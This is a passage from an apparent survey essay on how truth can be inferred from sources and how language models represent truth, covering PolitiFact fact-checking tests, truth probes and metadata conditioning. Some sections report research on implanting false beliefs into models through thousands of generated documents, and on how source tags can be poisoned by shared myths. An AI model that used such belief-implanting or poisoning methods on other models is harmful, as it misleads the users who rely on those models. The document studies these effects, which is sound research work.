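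In these text-mining tasks, a "true" label means that the sentence states the relation, so a medical paper that is wrong about magnesium still provides a "true" example. Like FEVER's labels, these labels concern what a text supports. This corresponds to the first layer of Google's *Knowledge-Based Trust* model, not the second, which concerns what is true of the world.

### Comparing the two routes

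| | Labelled facts | Inference from reports |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner observes | A claim and an annotator's verdict | Which sources asserted, denied or omitted a claim |
| What fixes the meaning of "true" | The annotators' instructions | Assumptions about sources, such as that most are better than chance |
| Coverage | Claims that someone chose to label | Claims that several sources discuss |
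| Effect of errors | The classifier learns consistent mistakes by labellers | Independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but shared ones can pass for truth |
| Main cost | People's time | Computing, and recording who said what |
| How to check success | Compare with labels kept out of training | Needs labels from outside the method |

At two minutes per claim, labelling FEVER once would take one person about 6,200 hours, or three years of full-time work. The Google project extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web, about 15,000 times the number of claims in FEVER. The labelled claims are also an unusual sample. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018) notes that editors handpicked the statements on sites like PolitiFact.

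The case for labels is still very strong, because they establish what the hidden variable stands for. With the six partisan newspapers, correctly labelled economic claims would show that the variable was party allegiance, not truth.

Labels also let us measure errors. If a model is right about 360 of 400 randomly chosen claims with reliable labels, its accuracy is 90%, give or take three points. Without labels, we can only estimate accuracy from the method's own assumptions, which can be badly wrong when sources copy each other. Raykar and colleagues suggest grading new classifiers against the inferred labels when there are no biopsies. But if all the radiologists miss the same kind of tumor, this would penalize a classifier for finding it. The researchers who developed methods that learn without labels still used labels, including ones from book covers, hand-checked films and biopsies, to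 show that the methods work.

A defender of inference can reply that for many claims, the labeller has to infer the label. Donald Trump said in a speech that American gross domestic product is never below zero. PolitiFact rated this Pants on Fire because official statistics showed that growth had been negative 42 times in 68 years. The journalists decided which source to trust, and the rating records their conclusion without their reasoning. For such claims, supervised training moves the inference from the machine to the journalist, who is probably better at it but can handle only a few claims a day. A biopsy or a program's output gives the labeller much more direct access to the fact.

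### A few verified facts and many inferred claims

The two routes can be combined. In Dawid and Skene's algorithm, one can fix q_i at 1 or 0 for each verified claim and let the algorithm infer the rest. Another option is to give a source its verified record as a starting count. A source that asserted 18 of 20 true claims would start with those 20 cases, and its estimated rate would then be

$$s_j=\frac{18+\sum_i q_i r_{ij}}{20+\sum_i q_i},$$

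where the sums cover only the unverified claims. Raykar and colleagues use starting counts of this kind to give a trusted expert more weight. In the Google project, starting from known facts helped more than adding the second layer did.

However, the unverified claims can outweigh the verified ones. Suppose we add 20 verified economic facts to the reports of the six partisan papers, and each party's line is right about ten of them. If the hidden variable is the truth, the papers' reports look like coin flips. If it is the government's line, the model fits the verified facts badly but explains the agreement on all the other claims. In the likelihood, each verified fact counts against the government's line about as much as two unverified claims count for it. With more than about 40 unverified claims, the algorithm would therefore still infer the government's line rather than the truth.

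A simple remedy is to estimate each paper's rates from the verified facts alone. All six would then come out near 50%, and the algorithm would rightly learn almost nothing about the economy from them. But an estimate from 20 facts could easily be wrong by ten percentage points. Another remedy is to add a second hidden variable for the party line, which would make better use of the unverified claims. With either remedy, the verified facts have to resemble the claims we want to judge, because a paper that reports football scores perfectly may still follow its party on unemployment.

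### Fifteen language models and one fact-checker

Recent language models can use a fact-checker's report without being trained on the fact-checker's ratings. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could predict PolitiFact's ratings of 6,137 claims. The models were also allowed to answer that they lacked enough information. They saw each claim and who had made it, and in some tests they also saw summaries of the PolitiFact articles that seemed most relevant. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

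| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average than comparable standard models. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot but not Google's, which rarely cited any pages. The curated summaries raised scores by 233% on average. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, rather than by how they reason about it.

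Their experiment doesn't support the second half of that conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The six summaries included the right one for 98% of the claims, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the rating. The search results have a similar problem because GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46% of its answers. An earlier paper, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with PolitiFact pages excluded from the search results. DeVerna and colleagues describe the accuracy on the six ratings in that test as low and inconsistent, ranging from 0 to 86%.

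Agreement with PolitiFact measures how well a model reproduces one organization's judgements of the claims it chose to check. If PolitiFact were wrong about 5% of claims, a model that copied its ratings would get a perfect score, and one that rated every claim correctly would get about 95%. The ratings also depend on more than truth. A statement can be rated Half True for leaving out important details, and under the definitions the models received, Pants on Fire differs from False only in that the claim is also ridiculous. When given summaries, GPT-4o with search matched PolitiFact's rating for only 64% of Pants on Fire claims, but for at least 93% of the claims in every other category. Low scores without summaries may therefore be partly due to disagreement about the scale. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy when it only had to choose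 between true and false.

The newest of the 15 models dates from March 2025, so current models may do much better without help. The weakness most relevant to inferring truth is that the models often gave a rating when the right summary was missing, though they should usually have answered that they lacked enough information. They also sometimes declined to give a rating when the right summary was there.

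## Do language models trained on plain text already infer what is true?

The language models that DeVerna and colleagues tested learned mainly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, where claims are rarely labeled true or false. This training could still teach a model something about truth if true claims tend to appear together. Someone who writes "It's well known that the moon landing was a hoax" is more likely to add that the Earth is flat than someone writing an astronomy textbook. A model that can tell the first claim is false will therefore predict the second one better.

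Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They looked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles where annotators had marked about 71,000 events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1% of the events were false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is fairly weak evidence, because the labels seem to describe whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that peace talks did not take place would contain a "certainly false" event, so the clustering may only show that some articles are largely about things that didn't happen.

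### One hidden bit

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether clustering is enough to teach a network about truth by building an artificial language in which they could control the clustering. Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are the attributes given for them, as in "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". Every subject has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, both are random picks from the full list of attributes. The two claims are therefore reliable or unreliable together, as if each example had a single author.

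Let T be 1 if an example is truthful and 0 if it is random. The network never sees T, but T helps to predict y′. In the main experiment there are 512 attributes, and 99% of the examples are truthful. A network that has memorized every correct attribute but does not use T can at best give the correct y′ a probability of about 0.99. Its average loss on y′ (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token) is 0.17 bits. A network that also uses T has no loss on truthful examples and a loss of 9 bits on random ones, where it must spread its probability evenly over 512 attributes. Since only 1% of examples are random, its average loss is 0.09 bits, so using T nearly halves the loss.

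As the number of attributes grows, the saving approaches

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{without }T}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{with }T} = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

It is largest, at one bit, when half of the examples are truthful, and zero when all of them are.

A network that knows the correct attributes can infer T from the first claim. If y differs from g(x), the example must be random. If y matches, the odds that the example is truthful rise from 99:1 to about 50,000:1, because a random attribute would match only one time in 512. The same arithmetic applies to Laplace's witness and his numbered urn.

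### How a small network can compute it

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, can do this with a single layer. The layer averages the tokens so far after multiplying each by a learned matrix W. In the simplest case, W acts on the first subject and attribute as follows:

$$We_x=-\alpha e_x+\beta u_{g(x)},\qquad We_y=\alpha e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta u_y.$$

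Here e is the vector for a token as input, u is the vector that raises the probability of a token as output, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject whose correct attribute is y. The first expression predicts the subject's correct attribute, and the second subtracts the attribute that appeared. The two expressions sum to zero if y is correct; otherwise no terms cancel, and the sum has a squared length of 2α² + 2β².

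Layer normalization then rescales the vector to a fixed length. After a true claim, the vector contains little besides the prediction for y′, so that prediction stays strong. After a false claim, the leftover terms take up part of the fixed length, which weakens the prediction.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a flat boundary separates true from false first claims after normalization, but that none does before it. Researchers call this separation a *linear encoding* of truth, meaning that true and false statements lie on opposite sides along a direction in the space of the network's internal values, or activations.

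### Facts first, truth later

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained such networks in full, the networks memorized facts long before they encoded whether a claim was true. In the main experiment, the network memorized the correct attributes in fewer than 1,000 batches of 128 examples. At that stage it gave the correct y′ a probability near 1 even after a false first claim. A simple classifier could not separate true from false examples by the network's activations until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and this change was abrupt. The order makes sense because a network can't compare a claim with a fact it has not yet memorized.

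At about the same time, the network began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false claim, so inferring truth made its output less truthful. In its training data, when the first claim was false, the second attribute was almost always wrong too, so predicting the correct one would have increased the loss.

The truth encoding took longer to appear when false examples were rarer, but it appeared even when only one example in a thousand was false. In that case, the formula gives a saving of 0.011 bits per prediction. With no false examples, the fully trained network did not develop the encoding.

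In this artificial language, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. False attributes are spread over hundreds of alternatives, so no single one appears as often. If most examples instead repeated the same wrong attribute, the network would presumably memorize that one and treat the correct attribute as a sign of an unreliable author.

### Checks on real models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as which languages people speak. Small transformers with two to nine layers again memorized the facts first and encoded truth later. However, they had again paired the sentences so that both were true or both were false.

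Models that learned from ordinary text provide a better test. Ravfogel and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-8B complete factual sentences about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, it gave the correct word a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. When they shifted its activations from the average for false statements toward the average for true ones, the probability of the correct word tended to rise, even after false sentences. So the model is sensitive to whether the preceding sentences are true, but the test doesn't show that this sensitivity arose because false claims cluster in its training text.

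Researchers can study Pythia-6.9B more closely because its developers released copies from many stages of training. In the table, uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction, and the last column is the probability that a classifier ranks a random true context above a random false one.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context | Truth classifier |
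|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The two phases are much harder to see here. All three measures start to rise between steps 1,000 and 3,000, although the gap in uncertainty keeps widening after memorization slows. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because training keeps presenting a real model with new facts. They also found no evidence that layer normalization creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Large models probably compute it differently, then, although the incentive to do so may be the same.

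### Truthful personas

Two years earlier, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) had proposed a similar explanation in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. No source is right about everything, so a model with a general notion of truth has to connect sources that are truthful about different topics. Joshi and colleagues suggest it can do this because truthful authors share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The model groups such authors into a truthful *persona* and infers from a text whether its author belongs to the group.

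They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear classifier that saw only Alpaca's activations at the end of a question could predict whether the coming answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%. The activations could not yet contain the answer, so they probably reflected the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

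Joshi and colleagues then gave Alpaca further training on different sets of answers and judged its new answers by hand. None of the test questions could be answered from facts in the training questions.

| Further training | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | Truthful answers on a second set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers from TruthfulQA | 58% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers from TruthfulQA | 7% | 31% |
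| Ordinary trivia questions | 15% | 45% |

Training on a fifth of TruthfulQA worked as well as training on four fifths of it, which suggests the training mostly brought out something already in the model. But a model could also exploit regularities in TruthfulQA. For example, Joshi and colleagues mention that "no" is often the right answer. On the second set, truthful training produced a gain of five points, well within the margin of error of about ten. The drop after untruthful training was much larger and harder to dismiss.

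In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues used small networks and equations by artificial authors. Each operator had two meanings, one randomly designated as true. An operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 by addition or 1 by subtraction. In one version, some authors used the true meanings of nearly all operators. The network predicted that a new truthful author would also use the true meaning of an operator absent from that author's earlier equations. In another version, each author was truthful about different operators, and the network predicted that the most truthful new author would get the unseen operator wrong. In the first version, classifiers could usually recover both answers from the network's activations, whichever type of author was writing. The network apparently computed both answers and then output the one that fit the author.

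The equations allow label swapping, because in one setup two authors prefer the "true" meanings and two prefer the others. As with the six partisan newspapers, the network can learn that there are two camps but not which one is right. Ravfogel and colleagues' examples don't have this ambiguity, because the true answers agree and the false ones are scattered. The examples also don't rely on differences in style between truthful and untruthful authors. Real text falls between these two cases, because many errors are scattered but many people share the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

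### The search for a truth direction

If a model encodes truth, researchers should be able to find the encoding in its activations. Collin Burns and colleagues looked for it without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as "Hanoi is in Vietnam" and "Hanoi is not in Vietnam", and searches for a direction in the activations that places the two statements far apart and gives them probabilities that add up to one.

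Truth passes this consistency test, but so do many other features. For example, a classifier might detect only whether a city is in Asia. For Asian cities it would give the plain statement a probability of 1 and the negated one 0, and for other cities it would do the reverse. It would be consistent on every pair, yet it would label "Paris is in France" false. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the test. In their experiments, methods of this kind found whatever feature was most prominent in the activations, which was not always knowledge. They expect future methods without labels to have similar problems, such as distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

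Marks and Tegmark (2023) used labels instead. In *The Geometry of Truth*, they recorded the activations of Llama 2 models on simple statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Their truth direction is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements,

$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}.$$

The labels serve only to find the direction, since the models had already learned from unlabelled text.

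A direction found this way might only track how probable a sentence is. For plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave the text. But for negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Negated statements can therefore help test whether a direction tracks truth or probability.

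Marks and Tegmark also show that some apparent truth directions work only for certain kinds of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along another at right angles to it in the middle layers. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, so a classifier trained on one kind would get the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model these two kinds shared a direction, whereas the smallest model grouped statements by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent more abstract ideas, potentially including truth. They acknowledge that a direction may instead represent something between surface features and truth, such as how closely "Beijing" is associated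 with "China".

They also tested whether the models use these activations. They took a prompt in which the model had to judge whether Chicago is in Canada and replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations at a few positions, including the end of the statement, shifted the model's verdict toward "TRUE" the most. This is better evidence than a classifier alone, which could pick up information that the model never uses.

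### Statements a model knows nothing about

A classifier with only two answers, true and false, cannot show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) therefore added a third answer, "neither", in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on some 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements used invented names that a model could not have learned about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

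Common two-answer classifiers, including Marks and Tegmark's, often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence, even though they had a way to signal uncertainty. These classifiers also transferred poorly from one topic to another. Asking the models directly worked better in some settings, but many models overused one answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own classifier, which uses the truth signal from every token of a statement instead of only the last, transferred best.

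Its directions for "true" and "false" were nearly independent, scoring 1.93 on a measure that equals 1 if the two lie on a single line and 2 if they are fully independent. A low score for "true" therefore doesn't imply that a model treats a statement as false. When the researchers pushed activations along the "true" direction, the effect specific to the correct words was almost three times as large as with Marks and Tegmark's method (0.44 compared with 0.16 on a standardized scale).

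The "neither" results are harder to interpret, because a classifier could recognize "Staakess" as an odd string of letters without detecting anything about the limits of the model's knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that their invented statements need further validation. Real statements about obscure subjects with ordinary-looking names would be a more convincing test.

### Truth from the probability of the text

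Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) do without activations in *Truth in Contrast*. They ask how probable a language model considers the same claim y after a description of factual statements and after a description of non-factual ones. The evidence for the claim is

$$E(y)=\log P(y\mid \text{factual})-\log P(y\mid \text{non-factual}).$$

This difference is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio like the guidebook's, with both rates taken from the language model. Adding the logarithm of the prior odds gives a result that can be converted into the probability that the claim is true. The subtraction helps because a rare name, for example, lowers both probabilities, so its effect largely cancels out. Srey and colleagues also adjust for the length of the claim and average over five pairs of descriptions.

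They tested the method on 48,680 statements in eight languages. In the table, ranking is the probability that a random true claim scores above a random false one. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the share of claims that are true.

| Method | Ranking, English | Ranking, average | Calibration error, average | Squared error, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing factual and non-factual conditions | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.115 | 0.241 |
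| Asking the model whether the claim is true or false | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.206 | 0.269 |
| Probability of the text alone | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.299 | 0.327 |

The new method has the lowest calibration error, but its probabilities carry little information. Answering 0.5 to every claim would give a squared error of 0.25, and the method's error is only slightly lower, at 0.241. In Hindi its calibration error is 0.06, yet it ranks a true claim above a false one only 58% of the time. Srey and colleagues accept that good calibration is of limited use when a method barely separates true claims from false ones. The result still shows that text prediction alone captures some information about truth, at least in English.

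### Training on thousands of invented documents

Researchers can test how strongly a model favors true claims by training it on text that contradicts them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 24 falsehoods, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with that description. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and further trained the model being tested on the mixture, one falsehood at a time.

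The falsehoods varied in plausibility, and the least plausible ones met the most resistance:

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Adopted, and hard to distinguish from real knowledge |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Adopted, and often hard to distinguish from real knowledge |
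| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly adopted, but distinguishable in the activations |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Adopted in some tests and rejected in others |

The models applied the false claims to other tasks. One that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the falsehood also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, but this reduced their acceptance of the falsehoods only slightly. The models also kept most of the falsehoods after a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to 1,200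 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference.

The model trained on the inverse cube law was less consistent. It used the law to solve physics problems but recognized it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage. Blatant errors may be harder to instill because the model weighs the new documents against what it learned earlier, much as a very low prior limits the effect of a report. The reason may also simply be that the original training text contained far more material that depended on the correct law. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

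When Slocum and colleagues only stated the falsehoods in a prompt, the models used them in tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found the same weakness even in models trained to adopt whatever facts the prompt contained, using 200 to 500 documents per fact. Those models abandoned the falsehoods more easily when challenged than 25 comparison models, each trained on 10,000 invented documents about a single falsehood.

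Slocum and colleagues also applied a truth classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements. It labelled most of the implanted falsehoods true and the original facts false. It did the same when the falsehood was only in the prompt, although the models did not keep asserting it when challenged. A truth direction can therefore reflect what the recent text asserts, even if the model has not lastingly adopted the claim.

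A stricter classifier, trained on examples of implanted facts, recognized most of the falsehoods. It missed all the events dated after the training data ended and three of the five earlier ones. Even its correct classifications may not show that the model represented the claims as false. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the classifier may have relied on that difference.

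All 40,000 documents come from one description, so together they deserve no more weight than a single source, even though accepting them might seem reasonable. A person who found the same fact in thousands of textbooks and newspapers would believe it too, and the model had no contrary evidence about events after its original training data ended. Slocum and colleagues also found that the apparent credibility of a document's source had little effect on what the models learned, which we would not expect from a learner that weighs its sources.

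Next-word training rewards a model for recognizing that the documents share an origin only if this helps predict their words. To predict the next invented document about baking, the model has to predict 450°F, even though the usual temperature is 350°F. It could have learned that one unreliable author writes this way and kept 350°F for everything else, especially since every invented document began with the same short tag. But the falsehood still affected the code it wrote and the estimates it made. The truth signals in Llama and Pythia therefore seem to be real by-products of predicting what people write, and further training on different text can change which claims they mark as true.

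## What changes when the source is written into the training data?

Developers usually train language models on text without telling them where each document came from, as Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi note in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025). Keeping at least the web address is fairly easy. A developer could then use it to trace a model's answers back to documents, help the model learn more from the same text, or weigh each claim by how reliable its source is. Only the last use helps to infer whether a claim is true. For example, a model might correctly trace its claim about the Aldwater fire to the guidebook's entry, even though the mill never burned.

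### Tracing an answer to a document

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues propose a method for tracing a model's answers to documents in its pretraining data. They give every document its own identifier, then tune the model on example questions so that it gives both an answer and the identifier of the document behind it. Writing such examples for the whole corpus could take a lot of work, so they write them for only some of the documents. They then test whether the model can also cite documents that appeared only in pretraining. It can do this only if it learned to link those documents' contents to their identifiers during pretraining.

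A correct citation lets a person look up the document and judge it, and could also help them see that several answers rest on the same page. However, an identifier for a single document has no track record, so a label for a whole guidebook would be more useful for judging reliability than a separate label for each entry.

### Learning more from the same text

Gao and colleagues put each training document's web address in front of its text, then finish training on text without addresses so that the model also works without them. They report in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) that this sped up pretraining by up to 33%. Adding a suitable address to the prompt after training further improved the model's results and reduced harmful outputs. Because of the cost, they did not repeat their training runs, but they expect the results to vary little between runs.

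Scrambled addresses worked about as well as real ones, so the model doesn't need to recognize an address as belonging to, say, an encyclopedia. The benefit seems to come from information about which documents belong together. That information isn't evidence of whether any of them are accurate.

Allen-Zhu and Li studied a related effect in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which found that a fully trained transformer stores about two bits of knowledge per parameter. They mixed useful documents about invented people with junk documents about so many other people that each appeared less than once on average. The model learned almost nothing from the junk. It answered questions about the useful documents better when those documents began with a fixed string, similar to a site's domain name.

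Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) compare this experiment with their own work in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* and point out that "useful" in this experiment means that the same people come up often. A site that published the same false story every day would also count as useful, so the string helps a model learn from sources that repeat themselves, whether or not they are right.

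Fan and colleagues compared web addresses, quality scores, and labels for topic and format, and only the addresses made training faster. The addresses improved results on later tasks only when the prompts were fairly long. Quality scores, the closest of these to a reliability rating, gave no clear benefit. Topic and format labels were still useful for steering what the model wrote.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) suggests why, using experiments on artificial languages in which the researchers controlled the hidden category behind each text. Models trained with metadata were worse than models trained without it at inferring the category from a short text, but caught up when the text was longer. If a label always gives the category, training does less to teach the model to infer it from the text.

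The same could happen with truth. The small network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained learned to detect a false first claim because this helped it predict the second claim. If every example had begun with a tag showing whether it was truthful, checking the first claim would not have improved that prediction, and the network would presumably never have developed its truth encoding. With a tag that only names the source, checking the first claim would still help somewhat, since most sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

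It is also unclear which part of an address helps. *Beyond URLs* (2025) examined 100 documents and found that much of the model's attention went to the opening "https://", which carries no information about the content. The domain name usually reflects a document's format and quality, while the rest of the address usually reflects its topic. The domain name alone helped less than the full address, so the benefit doesn't come only from knowing who published the text.

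### Learning which tag to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model can learn that one kind of source is reliable and then absorb more from it. In a 2024 summary of the work, Krasheninnikov compares this with trusting Wikipedia more than the message board 4chan. The experiment uses random strings in place of real sources, so the model has no earlier opinion of them. It works as follows:

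1. The researchers took 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each, such as when they were born and what they did. They replaced most of the names with random aliases, so that a question might ask when "xyz" was born.
2. They wrote definitions that link an alias to a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first string is one of two tags, which we can call the reliable and the unreliable tag.
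3. In the first stage, they trained a model, Pythia-2.8B, on questions about 2,000 of the aliases together with their definitions. For 1,000 aliases, the definition had the reliable tag and matched the answers. For the other 1,000, it had the unreliable tag and named the wrong person. Definitions and questions were always separate training examples.
4. In the second stage, they trained the model on definitions of 800 new aliases, half with each tag. All of these definitions were correct, and there were no questions about the new aliases.
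5. They then asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model answered questions about an alias better when its definition had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The difference was much larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it made less use of the unreliable ones in its answers.

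This is surprising because the second stage doesn't reward a model for treating the tags differently. It contains no questions about the new aliases, so using the definitions to answer such questions couldn't reduce the training loss. The first stage must have changed how the model learns from later text, an effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues call *implicit meta-learning*. They also found it with a second dataset about books and films, with Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models, with an image-recognition network, and weakly with a small network trained from scratch on a number puzzle.

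In a further test, the researchers varied how often the tags were right in the first stage. When the reliable tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect. When it was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag. Each alias came with five training questions, and their answers would usually be enough for a careful reasoner to reject a wrong definition, whatever its tag. So the model gave the source's reputation more weight than direct evidence about the claim.

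Word order matters too. The effect was clear only when the name came after both the tag and the alias. Part of the reason is that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". But with the order alias, name, tag, the effect disappeared when the researchers asked for the name and was weaker on the other questions. An attribution at the end of a sentence, as in "the mill burned down, according to the guidebook", may therefore influence learning less than one at the start.

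Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider three explanations. The simplest is that the model learns to read the tags as "is" and "is not". They find this insightful but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the tags affect what the model learns from new definitions, even though no question requires it.

Alternatively, the model may store every definition but retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers. If so, its activations during a question might show which tag the alias had. A linear classifier couldn't recover the tag from them, which is evidence against at least the simple version of this idea.

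The third explanation concerns the training steps. Each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and training on small batches favors parameters for which these directions are similar. The first stage may therefore bring the model to a point where learning a definition with the reliable tag also improves its answers about that alias. Measurements partly support this. Before the second stage, the directions for definitions and their questions were more similar for the reliable tag, but a measure that also depends on the size of the push showed no such difference. The effect also faded with larger batches, but so did the model's overall performance.

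Whatever the mechanism, the model learned to trust the reliable tag because the claims it marked agreed with the questions and answers in the training data. If those answers had repeated a common myth, the model would have learned to trust the tag on the myth instead. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and popular misunderstandings could poison a model in this way. As with the six partisan newspapers, agreement alone can't show which side is right, so the answers that establish a source's record need to be verified.

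### Text that comes with a warning

Labeling text as unreliable does not stop a model from absorbing it. In the first stage, every definition with the unreliable tag was wrong, and the model had 1,000 aliases to learn this from. It still answered questions about those aliases slightly worse than questions about aliases with no definition, so it had partly absorbed the wrong names.

Plain English did not work much better than random tags. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and wrote the definitions with "is" or "is not". Questions asking for the name behind an alias showed that the model had absorbed the "is" statements better, but questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, showed no such advantage. This may be partly because the model learned few attributes from either kind of statement. Still, a reader who understood the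 words would have treated "xyz is not Cleopatra" very differently from "xyz is Cleopatra".

Slocum and colleagues tested a subtler signal, the apparent authority of a document. They rewrote their invented documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to attribute them to fictional ones, or to remove all such names. These changes did not affect how far the model adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered adoption on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer.

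This result is weaker evidence against source weighting than it seems, because the model was trained on 40,000 documents about each claim. If each document multiplied the odds of the claim by only 1.01, and the model treated them all as independent, they would together multiply the odds by more than 10¹⁷². Even a learner that weighed its sources would therefore end up certain, whether each source was excellent or only slightly better than chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model ignores authority. Adoption typically began between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a test near that range would be more informative.

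A tag's wording also matters less than how the training examples use it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* put false statements inside a tag labelled "facts" and trained a model on documents that treated them as true. The more false statements the model trained on, the more often it adopted new ones that appeared in the tag. It learned to accept whatever the tag contained, even though everything in the tag during training had been false.

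These experiments are small or artificial, but they suggest that a model trained on "source S said x" may still treat x as true, which is a problem for plans that rely on written attribution, such as LawZero's. The model has to learn x to predict the sentence, with or without the attribution. The attribution affects how the model uses x mainly when attributions were informative in earlier training. A developer would therefore need many verified claims from both reliable and unreliable sources, and would have to test the model on claims it has seen only from unreliable ones.

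### When sources in the prompt disagree

Sources also appear in models' prompts, for instance when a chatbot searches the web and finds pages that contradict each other. Weighing the sources should be easier then, because the model has both at once. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models handle such conflicts. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible.

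They first showed a model both tables without sources and recorded the probability it gave to answer A. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and recorded how far that probability moved:

$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone}).$$

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. They also broadly agreed in ranking government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. They preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Since the sources were invented, they had no track record, and the models could judge them only by type. The ranking may be sensible on average, but Schuster and colleagues note that institutions can be captured by outside interests, and that individuals are sometimes more credible.

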